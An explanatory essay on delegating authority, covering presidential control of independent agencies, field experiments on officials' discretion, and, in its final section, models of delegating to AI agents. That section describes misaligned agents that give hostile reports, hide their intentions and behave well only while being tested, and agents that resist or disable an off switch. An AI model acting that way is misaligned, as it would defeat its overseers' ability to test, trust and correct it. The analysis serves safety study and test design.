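Gorsuch gave a historical version of the same argument. Before 1935, Congress risked strengthening the president whenever it gave lawmaking powers to a commission. Afterwards it created a series of independent agencies with broader powers. The timing fits the theory, but Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress in the years after the 1935 decision, as they had when Congress created the FTC in 1914. Conflict with the sitting president therefore cannot explain why they insulated agencies from him, though they may have been thinking about his successors.

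The flood-defence example shows how much Congress can lose when the president gains control of a commission. Suppose that, compared with the chamber, the commission wants to spend £10 million more and the president £25 million more. With the best cap for the commission, £90 million, the chamber's loss is 0.009. If the president can now replace the commissioners until they do what he wants, the loss under the same cap rises to 0.046. The chamber would rather write the budget itself on its committee's advice, which would reduce the loss to 0.031. But the president prefers the existing law and would veto the change, so the loss would stay at 0.046 unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override him.

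Gorsuch raised this problem when he asked whether Congress would have delegated so much had it known that presidents would control these agencies. He expected a president to veto any attempt to take the powers back. In earlier cases, the Court had removed the unlawful protection and left the rest of the law standing, so the agency kept its powers. When Congress writes new laws, it can take the ruling into account before delegating. If the theory is right, laws written under divided government after the ruling should contain more detail and give commissions less discretion.

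In Gailmard and Patty's theory of expertise, officials learn partly because they expect to keep their jobs, so a commissioner who may have to leave at any time also has less reason to master the subject.

Some independence may survive. The opinion leaves open the status of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, and of judges on specialised bodies such as the Tax Court. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court allowed Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, to keep her job while her case continues. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the vote was five to four. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads *Cook* as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct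 history. Dozens of other agencies have protections like the FTC's, and the Service considers these legally precarious.

Congress can still use procedural rules to limit a commission that the president controls. If the Senate refuses to confirm his nominees, a quorum rule would stop the agency from acting with too few members. Congress could also require a supermajority for major decisions. On most commissions, the president's party is allowed only a bare majority of seats, so at least one member from the other party would have to agree. If the supermajority were a share of all seats, including vacant ones, a president who fired the opposition members would leave the agency unable to make major decisions instead of gaining control of it. That outcome would suit Congress if it feared what the agency might do, but not if it needed the agency to act.

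## Field studies: what happens when officials gain or lose discretion

Statutes show how much discretion a legislature granted, but not whether officials used it well. To judge that, researchers need decisions whose quality they can measure. They can do this for purchases of printing paper, but not for a flood-defence budget, where nobody can say even afterwards what the right amount was. Paper of a given type is the same whoever buys it, so an official who pays less for it has done better.

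*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports a two-year experiment on purchases of this kind with the government of Punjab, a Pakistani province of 110 million people.

### Procurement officers in Punjab

Each government office in Punjab has a procurement officer, who collects quotes, chooses a supplier and checks the delivery. The supplier is paid only after the Accountant General, a separate federal agency with an office in each district, approves the paperwork. Its staff can delay payment by asking for more documents, which gives them power over the officers. When the researchers asked officers what would damage their careers, the officers named incomplete documents as a severe problem much more often than overpaying.

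In 2014 Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided 688 offices into four groups, and 587 took part. One group received more autonomy, another received performance pay, a third received both, and the fourth carried on as before.

Officers in the autonomy group got cash to spend on purchases of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in total without prior approval, though auditors could still examine these purchases after the end of the year. For the officers' other purchases, the finance department limited the overseer's discretion by issuing a checklist of the documents that the Accountant General could lawfully demand.

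Performance pay depended on a committee's ranking of officers by the value for money they achieved. The top 7.5% received two months' salary, the next 22.5% one month's, and the next 45% half a month's.

The researchers compared about 21,000 purchases of 25 standard goods, adjusting for the features of each item. Autonomy reduced prices by 8% to 9%. Performance pay reduced them by about 3%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Officers in every group bought the same kinds of goods in similar quantities, so those with more autonomy were not saving money by buying lower-quality goods. The researchers estimated that the savings from autonomy would pay for five schools or 75 hospital beds.

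### The overseer who lost power

In the standard model, the principal's aims are right by definition, but in Punjab delegation took control away from another official, who had interests of his own. Bandiera and colleagues call an official "aligned" if he acts in the public's interest, and "misaligned" if he wants bribes or avoids effort. The table shows the prices they use to illustrate their model, where 100 is the lowest price a supplier would accept.

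| Procurement officer | Overseer | Price with prior approval | Price without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100 | 100 |
| Aligned | Misaligned | 135 | 100 |
| Misaligned | Aligned | 113 | 123 |
| Misaligned | Misaligned | 138 | 123 |

An honest overseer restrains a corrupt officer, but a corrupt overseer takes a bribe on top of whatever the officer takes. If half the officers and half the overseers are corrupt, abolishing prior approval reduces the average price from 121.5 to 111.5. With the same share of corrupt officers, prior approval is worth keeping only if fewer than one in six overseers is corrupt.

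The model also explains why performance pay might do little. A bonus that makes a misaligned officer behave like an aligned one lowers the price by 13 under an aligned overseer but by only 3 under a misaligned one, because the misaligned overseer takes most of the saving for himself.

To test this, the researchers used the share of purchases that each district's office had approved in June, the last month of the financial year, when unspent budgets lapse, as a proxy for the overseer's behavior. A high share suggests that the office had been holding up payments, whether through slowness or to extract bribes. Where the share was below 22%, autonomy had no effect on prices, but under the slowest overseers it reduced them by up to 20%. Performance pay, by contrast, reduced prices by 6% under prompt overseers and had no effect where the share was above 48%.

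This comparison is weaker evidence than the average effect of autonomy. The researchers thought of it only after talking to participants during the experiment. They also randomized treatments across officers but could not randomize overseers, so the slow districts may have differed from the prompt ones in other ways. The pattern still held in several checks, including one for officers who submitted their paperwork late.

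Under the model, offices that received both treatments should have saved at least as much as those that received autonomy alone, but the effect of the combination fell between the effects of the two separate treatments. This may be due to chance, or the bonuses may have changed how officers used their autonomy.

Greater autonomy also led officers with slow overseers to spend more time on procurement. By a rough calculation, the extra time accounts for 62% of the fall in prices. This agrees with Aghion and Tirole's argument that people put more effort into decisions they control.

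The officers were choosing suppliers and prices for goods that colleagues had requested, not making policy. Every office in the experiment had to report its purchases online, and researchers visited some offices to check the entries. Officers who expected these visits had less opportunity to misuse the cash than they would if a government abolished prior approval and checked nothing. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the experiment, therefore recommends combining greater autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. The officers had this autonomy for only a year. The researchers found no sign that its effect changed in that time, but dishonest officers might need longer to find the loopholes.

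### Pollution inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more evidence on the value of what officials know than the Punjab experiment, which does not show whether officers knew anything their overseers did not. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. They doubled the inspection rate for about half of the plants and assigned the extra visits at random, so the regulator's staff had no say in which plants received them.

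Duflo and colleagues found that, under the programme, the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for violations, but compliance with pollution standards rose only slightly. The regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were several times the legal limit. Extreme polluters matter most for enforcement because they bear most of the burden of regulation. In an early version of the study, Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary one, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

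When the regulator's staff choose which plants to inspect, they concentrate on those they expect to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues found that these plants may receive ten visits a year, while half of all plants receive less than one. The researchers then modeled how the regulator chooses plants and how plants respond, and used the model to simulate other policies. In these simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

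That figure depends on the model, because the experiment added random inspections to the regulator's own instead of replacing them. The regulator might already have been visiting the worst plants, in which case extra visits would have achieved less, however it chose them. The model is meant to account for this, but its estimate is less certain than the experiment's finding that the extra visits had little effect.

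The regulator's choices were valuable even though, as the same study found, its information about pollution was poor. A simple calculation shows how. Suppose 5 plants out of 100 are extreme polluters. A hundred random visits will reach extreme polluters about five times. Suppose instead that an inspector visits each of five suspects ten times and spreads the other 50 visits evenly over the remaining plants. If only one of his suspects is an extreme polluter, he will reach extreme polluters about 12 times. A rule that sends inspectors to all plants equally discards the inspector's information, weak as it is. But the inspector would do much better with accurate readings from every chimney, so the regulator could improve enforcement by buying better monitors as well as by giving its staff discretion.

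### Autonomy and unfinished projects in Nigeria

Experiments with real officials are rare because a government has to agree to treat similar offices differently. Most researchers instead compare organisations that already differ. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (2018), Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger compared 63 organisations in the Nigerian civil service. They used independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects, such as boreholes and buildings. They also interviewed officials and scored each organisation on how much autonomy it gave its staff and how heavily it relied on incentives and monitoring.

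Rasul and Rogger found that organisations scoring one standard deviation higher on autonomy had project completion rates about 18% higher, while those scoring one standard deviation higher on incentives and monitoring had completion rates about 14% lower. Several organisations carried out the same type of project, such as boreholes, so the researchers could compare completion rates within each type.

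The Nigerian results could also arise because success leads to autonomy. A ministry may leave a capable department alone and watch a failing one closely, and the failing department would then have both more monitoring and more unfinished projects. The Punjab experiment makes it more believable that autonomy improves performance, because extra autonomy was assigned by lottery there and officers still performed better. It gives less support to the finding that incentives and monitoring do harm, since performance pay in Punjab had either a good effect or none. The Nigerian score combines incentives with monitoring, so monitoring might account for the harm, since the need for prior approval, a form of monitoring, raised prices in Punjab.

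### Officials who disagree with the president

None of these studies measured how far the officials' aims differed from the principal's. Party allegiance is a rough measure of that difference. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They also had data on cost overruns for the contracts that procurement officers managed.

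Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same officer under different presidents. When a Republican replaces a Democrat in the White House, Democratic officers become misaligned and Republican officers become aligned, while their jobs and experience stay the same. Anything that affects all contracts, such as a rise in steel prices, affects both groups. When an officer's party did not hold the presidency, cost overruns were 8% higher than the average overrun. If the average overrun were 10%, a misaligned officer's would be 10.8%, so the effect on total spending is small.

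This supports the claim that a principal does better with an ally, but the mechanism differs from the standard model's. In that model, a biased official works as hard as an unbiased one but uses his knowledge to get a different policy. A Democratic procurement officer would not obviously advance any policy by letting a Republican president's contracts run late or over budget. Spenkuch and colleagues think that officials lose morale when they disagree with the organisation's mission. If so, giving an official less discretion would not solve the problem, and might make it worse by making him care even less about the result.

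The design cannot separate the effect of morale from the effect of how new superiors treat an officer they distrust. An officer might lose staff or receive harder contracts after a change of president. Party is also only a rough guide to what officials want at work, so the average may understate how poorly officials perform when they disagree strongly with the president about their own agency's task.

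### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In hiring, discretion can make results worse. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the rating but could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one.

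After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 15% longer, a substantial gain in jobs where people leave quickly and firms have to keep training replacements. Hoffman and colleagues then asked whether managers improved on the test when they overruled it. Among managers with similar applicants, the more often they overruled the test, the sooner their hires left. If managers had usually overruled it because they noticed something in interviews that the questionnaire missed, those who did so more often should have hired better workers.

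Managers chose how often to overrule the test, so those who did it most may have been worse managers in general or may have had less attractive jobs to offer. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing locations over time and adjusting for the mix of applicants. Length of service is also an incomplete measure of a good worker. A manager might knowingly hire someone more productive who will leave earlier, though output data from some firms did not suggest this.

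Hoffman's result can be reconciled with the one from Gujarat, where officials' judgement was valuable, because the alternatives to judgement were very different. A random inspection uses no information about the plant, so even a poorly informed regulator can improve on it. The hiring test drew on the records of many earlier workers, so managers had little useful information to add, while their personal preferences were as strong as before. Like a minister who already knows roughly what the right budget is, the firms had less reason to put up with bias.

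### Leaving, effort and learning

A principal who restricts her officials may also lose expertise over time. In Gailmard and Patty's theory, discretion and secure tenure reward officials for learning, so officials who lose influence should leave or stop studying.

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis studied departures using records on millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They found that senior career officials were more likely to leave after presidential elections. Departures rose most at the start of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the new president's. They also found some evidence that officials just below the top stayed longer after an election, perhaps because the vacancies above them improved their chances of promotion.

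An election does not change a career official's salary, so these departures suggest that influence over policy matters to officials. But officials may also retire at the start of a new term because the timing is convenient, and the study measured the outlook of agencies, not of the individuals who left. Spenkuch and colleagues, who knew each official's party, found no partisan cycle in departures from the civil service. Both findings could be true if the effect is mainly limited to senior staff in a few agencies, whose departures would barely affect the figures for the whole service.

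In *Politicization and Expertise* (2019), Mark Richardson used a survey of senior federal officials and found that career officials were more inclined to leave, and less inclined to invest in expertise, where political appointees had more influence over policy at their expense. Of these studies, this is the closest to a test of Gailmard and Patty's theory. Its main weakness is that it relies on officials' own accounts. Someone unhappy at work may both exaggerate the appointees' influence and say that he plans to leave. Presidents may also send more appointees to agencies where morale is already poor.

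The Punjab experiment used random assignment but tests a smaller part of the theory. Officers who gained authority spent more time on procurement, which shows that discretion can motivate effort. But an extra hour spent collecting quotes brings a lower price the same week, whereas the theory is about learning that takes years to produce benefits. Testing that part requires a change in job security.

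### Schedule Policy/Career

In June 2026, an order by President Trump, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026), moved about 8,000 career US federal employees into a category with weaker job protection. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that they can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The category revives Schedule F, which Trump created in 2020 and President Biden abolished the following year.

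Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's 229-page appendix. According to the director of the Office of Personnel Management, 97% are at or above the highest grade of the general pay scale. Most are managerial, but others are for lawyers, budget analysts, and epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Coverage varies greatly by agency. The Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees, transferred 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000, transferred 81.

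The order argues that secure tenure also protects people who do their jobs badly, a point that Gailmard and Patty's model largely leaves out. According to the order, only a quarter of federal supervisors believe they could remove a serious underperformer. In the model, officials who have not gained expertise leave for better pay, so their job security does little harm. If they actually stay, weaker protection could improve the service by making them easier to replace.

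The effect on learning depends on how likely officials think they are to lose their jobs. The zealot in the earlier example would accept a loss of up to 1.20 to become an expert. If his chance of keeping the job falls from 100% to 90%, he would still accept a loss of up to 1.16, so he still learns if doing so means a loss of 1. He stops learning when the chance falls below half. The order also directs agencies to set aside bonuses for outstanding work by employees in the new category. If these halved the gap between his pay and what he could earn outside, he would accept a loss of up to 1.25, even with the greater risk of dismissal. An administration could therefore do a great deal of damage to expertise by firing officials for disagreeing with it, but might do little if it rarely fired anyone.

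Any damage should be greater among budget examiners than among epidemiologists, because examiners may spend years learning how one department hides its costs, while epidemiologists can use most of what they know elsewhere. The heavy coverage of the Office of Management and Budget makes it a good place to look for this effect.

It is too early to measure this. An official who stopped learning in June still knows what he learned before, so the quality of decisions may not suffer for years. Resignations and firings would appear sooner, but researchers first need to know whom the order covers. Wagner (2026) reports in *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* that limited public documentation has made the order's scope hard to determine.

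Comparing the transferred officials with those left out will also be difficult, because the administration chose the positions and the two groups therefore differed from the start. Officials outside the category may also expect to join it. MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that OPM had originally estimated that about 50,000 positions would move, and quotes a senior official in June as having no plans to add more at that time. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that by August the department was looking for more positions to convert. If officials who still have protection have already begun to study less, the comparison will understate the damage.

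### The court cases

The category remains in force while several lawsuits challenge it. Federal law lets the president exempt positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" from the usual protections. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in one of the cases, argues that Congress meant this phrase to cover political appointees, not career staff. The challengers also argue that the government cannot remove an employee's existing protection without notice and a hearing. Bednar suspects the administration began with senior positions because they best fit the wording of the law, and that it will add others if it wins. He expects the challengers to have a harder time in the Supreme Court than in the lower courts.

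The government has asked the court to dismiss the claims brought by the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The two sides finished their written arguments on that request on 6 November 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* showed no ruling by the middle of the month. The government made a similar request on 7 October in a case brought by a union, according to the Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*. The largest federal employees' union dropped its own suit to join a third case, in Maryland.

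The administration has also justified firings by the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution, without relying on the new category. In October, federal judge Jesse Furman ruled that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Furman did not decide whether the president may use the exemption that Congress wrote into the law.

### Bias, information and authority

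A full test of Dessein's theorem would vary who decides, how biased the agent is, and how much each side knows. The table shows what varied in each study.

| Study | Who decides | Bias | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues, Punjab | Changed at random | Approximated for overseers by late approvals | Not varied |
| Duflo and colleagues, Gujarat | Random assignment for extra inspections only | Not measured | Value of the regulator's knowledge estimated with a model |
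| Rasul and Rogger, Nigeria | Differed between organisations | Not measured | Not measured |
| Spenkuch and colleagues, United States | Not varied | Changed with the president's party | Not varied |
| Hoffman and colleagues, hiring | Managers differed in how often they overruled the test | Inferred from poor results | Changed when firms introduced the test |
| Bolton and colleagues, United States | Not measured directly | Agencies differed in distance from the president | Not measured |
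| Richardson, United States | Appointees' influence differed between agencies | Not the main comparison | Investment in expertise was an outcome |

The hiring study comes closest to covering all three, but the only change the firm clearly decided on was introducing the test. The researchers had to infer managers' bias from the workers those managers hired, and could not fully separate it from honest mistakes. That distinction matters to a principal because training might correct a mistake but would not change what a manager wants.

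The Punjab study has the strongest evidence on authority, but it does not compare delegation with communication. Before the experiment, procurement officers chose the supplier themselves rather than advising a principal, and an overseer could hold up the payment. The result therefore bears more directly on vetoes than on advice. It is consistent with Dessein's finding that a veto often does harm, though in Punjab the harm came from overseers misusing the veto, not from distorted proposals.

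A government could extend the Punjab design at little expense, because the online system already recorded what every office paid for each item. It could tell a random half of the overseers the usual price of each item, and separately choose at random which officers needed prior approval. An honest overseer who knew the usual price could spot an inflated bill without asking for more documents, so giving officers autonomy should save less money in his district. A corrupt overseer could use the same prices to work out how large a bribe the officer could afford.

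## AI agents: models of delegation and the autonomy granted so far

Researchers could estimate the aims of the officials in these field studies from their party, their careers or the prices they paid. They have less evidence about the aims of an AI agent. Its developer trains it on large amounts of text and then rewards it for answers that score well, and neither step reveals exactly what the finished system will aim for. Dessein's theorem favours delegating to an agent with a small bias, but it assumes that the principal knows the bias. As He and colleagues found, people tend to guess an AI agent's preferences from their own.

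The bias may also vary between tasks. Suppose an AI agent overspends by £10 million on nine flood programmes out of ten and by £80 million on the tenth. Its average bias is £17 million, and a steady bias of that size would give the minister a loss of 0.029. But squared loss weights the rare large error much more heavily, so her expected loss is 0.073, only slightly better than the 0.083 she would expect from guessing every budget herself. If she could tell which programmes the agent gets badly wrong, she could guess the budgets for those and delegate the rest, and her expected loss would fall to 0.017.

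A government might use copies of the same AI agent for a hundred programmes. Suppose the agent's bias is £10 million per programme, either up or down, and the minister does not know which. If she used a hundred officials with independent biases of that size, most of their errors would cancel out, and total spending would typically be wrong by about £100 million. The copies all err in the same direction, so their total would be wrong by £1 billion. But what she learns about one copy applies to the others, so a few audits could reveal the bias of all of them.

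The minister can also get an AI agent's expertise without giving it discretion. In Gailmard and Patty's model, an official learns only if he expects enough discretion to make the effort worthwhile. An AI agent has learned most of what it knows before the minister first uses it, and her department pays for it with money. She can limit it to giving advice without making it less expert. This removes one reason to delegate, but she may still lack the time to decide everything herself, and a biased AI agent may still give vague or misleading advice.

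### Trust in some decisions and in all of them

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who is unsure about an AI agent's accuracy, alignment and reach. Accuracy is how close the agent's beliefs are to the truth, and alignment is how closely its aims match the principal's. Reach is the set of problems and options open to the agent, which may be larger than the principal's.

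In one example, a gamble is worth −5, 3 or 8 to the principal, with equal probability. The average is 2, so without more information she always accepts. The agent can rule out one of the two wrong values before it decides. If it shared her aims, it would accept unless it had ruled out 8, and she would gain 2.33 on average. But it values every gamble at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. It therefore accepts some bad gambles and rejects some good ones, and she gains only 1.92 on average, slightly less than the 2 she would gain by deciding alone.

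A smaller bias would do no harm in this example. If the agent valued every gamble 0.9 higher or lower than she does, it would make the same choices as an agent that shared her aims. As with the single flood barrier, a bias matters only when it is large enough to change the choice between accepting and rejecting.

Trusting an AI agent with every possible decision is far more demanding. Herrmann and colleagues prove that the principal, on learning what the agent believed and wanted, would have to find that it shared every preference she had between two options. Even a tiny bias breaks this condition. Suppose an AI agent wants every budget to be £1 million higher than the minister does. She would lose almost nothing by letting it set an ordinary budget. But if it were choosing between a formula that always gives the right budget and one that always gives £1 million more, it would choose the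 second, and she would do better to make that choice herself.

If the minister and the AI agent share aims, the condition concerns only beliefs. Whenever she learns that the agent expects a quantity to be at least some figure, she must expect at least that figure too. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved this in 2021 and called the condition "total trust".

The minister needs much less trust to delegate a single kind of decision. Suppose a river floods in half of all years, and hiring pumps saves £1 million when it does. A timid AI agent puts the chance of a flood at 60% before every flood and at 40% before every dry year. If pumps cost £500,000, the minister gains nothing on average by guessing, while the AI agent hires them only before floods and saves her an average of £250,000 a year. If they cost £900,000, the agent never hires them, although someone who knew that a flood always follows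 a 60% forecast would hire them then. She would disagree with that choice, but she would do no worse than by guessing. She can therefore let the agent decide about pumps at any price without trusting it with anything else.

Reach can matter more than accuracy or alignment. In another example, the principal faces one of three gambles at random and gains an average of 0.67 by accepting only those that do not lose money on average. An agent with the same beliefs and aims can also find two better gambles, and gains an average of 1.9 across all five. The principal would benefit from delegating even if the agent kept 1 for itself. But greater reach can also make her worse off, because an AI agent that can sign contracts can make mistakes that one limited to drafting them cannot.

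Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal who faces many similar decisions could delegate some of them and compare the results. They point out that this becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Their theorems assume that the AI agent has consistent beliefs and preferences, which real systems may lack.

### Limits on what an AI agent knows

A principal who thinks an AI agent might be hostile can limit what the agent knows as well as what it decides. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) models this as a choice of which facts about patients to reveal to the agent before asking it which patients need treatment.

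Suppose a hospital knows from its records that a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating someone who needs it is worth 1, treating someone who does not is worth −1, and leaving someone untreated is worth 0. With no further information, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. It then gives an AI agent a feature, such as a heartbeat pattern, that divides patients into one group of 40% and another of 60%. The hospital does not know how the feature relates to the treatment. The agent reports the share of each group that needs treatment, and the hospital treats any group where that share is at least half.

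In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI agent reports this, and the hospital gets 0.4. But a hostile AI agent could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital then treats the larger group, none of whom benefit, and gets −0.6.

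The hospital can limit this harm by revealing only features that pick out rare groups. Suppose a feature marks just under 20% of patients. To get the rest treated, the AI agent would have to claim that at least half of them need treatment. That would be more than 40% of all patients, so the hospital would know the claim was false. The agent can therefore affect only the marked group. If the feature marked exactly 20%, the agent could claim that half of the other 80% needed treatment, and the worst case would fall to −0.4.

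| Information given to the AI agent | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A feature that marks just under 20% of patients | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| A feature that marks 40% of patients | +0.4 | −0.6 |

If the hospital weighs the two cases by the chance that the AI agent is helpful or hostile, it should reveal the 40% feature when the chance of hostility is below a third. It should reveal only the rarer feature when that chance is between a third and a half, and nothing when it is above a half.

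The hospital is safer when few patients need treatment. If 30% need it and the hospital will accept mistreating at most 10% of patients, it can reveal any features that together single out no more than 10%. The AI agent cannot get the other 90% treated, because the hospital knows that most of them do not need it.

This protection requires reliable records about the whole group, which a hospital would not have for a new treatment. Fudenberg and Liang also consider only an AI agent that is completely helpful or completely hostile, and leave partial alignment to later work. An AI agent that recommends treatment slightly too often would do less damage than a completely hostile one, so a hospital that planned for the worst case might withhold too much.

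### Tests that resemble real tasks

A principal can also test an AI agent before using it, but a misaligned agent that recognises the test can behave well until it has passed. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study an agent that cannot tell tests from real tasks or remember the tests it has already taken. The principal could arrange this by running identical copies of the agent on tasks that look alike.

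Suppose a misaligned AI agent gains R from acting badly in a real task and loses 1 from acting well. The principal will use it only if it acts well in all N tests. Since every task looks the same, it has to act well with the same probability, p, each time. Its expected payoff is

pᴺ × [(1 − p)R − p].

If it always acts badly, it never gets a real task. If it always acts well, it gets the task but not the result it wants. It does best by mixing the two, with

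p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 1 and a single test, it acts well, and so passes, 25% of the time. With five tests, it acts well about 42% of the time but passes all five only 1.3% of the time. With ten tests, it passes less than once in 2,000 attempts, while an aligned AI agent always passes.

Tests can also improve how a misaligned AI agent behaves after it passes. If R is 4, the agent is willing to act well up to 80% of the time in return for being used. At 80%, a principal who gains 4 from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one would gain 3 on average. She can get close to this average by running many tests with a pass mark just below 80%.

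However, she must commit to the pass mark. If she were willing to use an AI agent she knew to be misaligned, it would have no reason to behave well in the tests. Chen and colleagues show that, without commitment, she can do no better than if she identified and rejected the misaligned AI agents. Commitment matters even more if the AI agent can remember its earlier tests. She can then keep it uncertain by choosing the number of tests at random, but only if she sticks to that number even when that means using the AI agent untested.

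The method depends on how closely the tests resemble real work. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) warns that an AI agent that can tell tests from real work may hide its intentions during testing. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose a misaligned agent if every clue it might see in a real task also appears in some of the tests. But if a clue appears only in real work, such as a payment that actually reaches a bank account, the agent can behave well until it sees that clue.

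### When an AI agent gains by waiting

An AI agent may also have to choose whether to act or leave the decision to a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) is an early model of this choice. The agent aims to satisfy the person's preferences but is unsure what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the agent off.

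Let U be the plan's value to the person, with switching off worth 0. If the person knows U and chooses accordingly, the AI agent never loses by waiting, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over everything the AI agent thinks possible. The left side is the value of letting the person block harmful plans. The right side is the best the AI agent can do by deciding alone. Waiting is strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

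Suppose an AI agent thinks there is a 75% chance that a flood barrier is worth 1 to the minister and a 25% chance that it is worth −1. Building at once is worth 0.5 on average, and waiting for her to decide is worth 0.75 if she always chooses correctly. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.75 − e, so the agent should wait only if she is wrong less than 25% of the time. If the agent is 95% sure that the barrier is worth 1, it should wait only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

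*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. In a more recent version, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an AI agent still has less reason to defer to a person if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows that the person is irrational.

Critics object that deference based on doubt will disappear as the AI agent learns, perhaps when it is most capable. A developer could make it doubt itself more than the evidence justifies, but it would then be less useful, especially if it had many options to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent can learn about the person's wishes in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) showed that a programming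 mistake about which wishes are possible can also remove the agent's reason to obey.

The result also assumes that the AI agent has no bias. An agent whose objective favoured spending £10 million more than the minister wanted on every programme would do worse by that objective if it gave her the chance to refuse.

### People who stop looking for themselves

Even an unbiased AI agent can leave a principal worse off if people around it stop learning. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans model a principal who gives authority to either a person or an AI agent. The AI agent's choices may be closer to what the principal wants, but a person with authority has more reason to find out which options are good. A principal who needs that effort may leave the person in charge and invest less in making the AI agent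 reliable.

The earlier example of the barrier sites illustrates the possible loss, though it is simpler than their model. An official who searches alone finds a suitable site 80% of the time. Suppose an AI agent makes the decision whenever it finds a site, which happens half the time. The official's search then matters only in the other half, so he works less hard and succeeds 40% of the time. The chance that at least one of them finds a site falls to 70%. Adding the AI agent lowers this chance unless the agent succeeds at least 75% of the time on its own.

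*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes that people sometimes do tasks an AI agent could handle, so that they keep the experience they need to step in, according to The Decoder. This slows routine work in return for better supervision. In Athey and colleagues' model, however, the difficulty is motivation, and people may put little effort into practice tasks if they know the AI agent will decide the important cases.

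### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah is letting AI agents, in stages, make some medical decisions. The state agrees to suspend certain rules for a limited period, partly so that it can study the results and gather evidence it does not yet have. The Utah Department of Commerce says that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

A Utah pilot tests an AI agent from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments for adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the agent issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician checks a sample of prescriptions once a week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

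Nolla's AI agent can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it does not handle severe acne. This restriction resembles the permitted sets in Holmström's model, such as a budget cap, which limit how far a known bias can move the outcome. Nolla's short list of mild treatments instead limits the damage from any kind of mistake.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI agent's recommendations in real cases. This is evidence that the agent is competent, but not necessarily that it is aligned, because the agent and the clinicians would also agree if both were too ready to prescribe. The first stage is also too small to reveal rare harms. If none of the 100 patients suffered a serious side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. With 600 patients, it could still be as high as 0.5%.

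Cost also favours looser review. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*), which leaves little to pay a physician. Suppose a review takes $5 of a physician's time and catches every mistake. If 4% of prescriptions are wrong, checking each one is worthwhile only if the average mistake does more than $125 of harm. Mistakes with many drugs would do that much harm, though mistakes with an acne cream may not.

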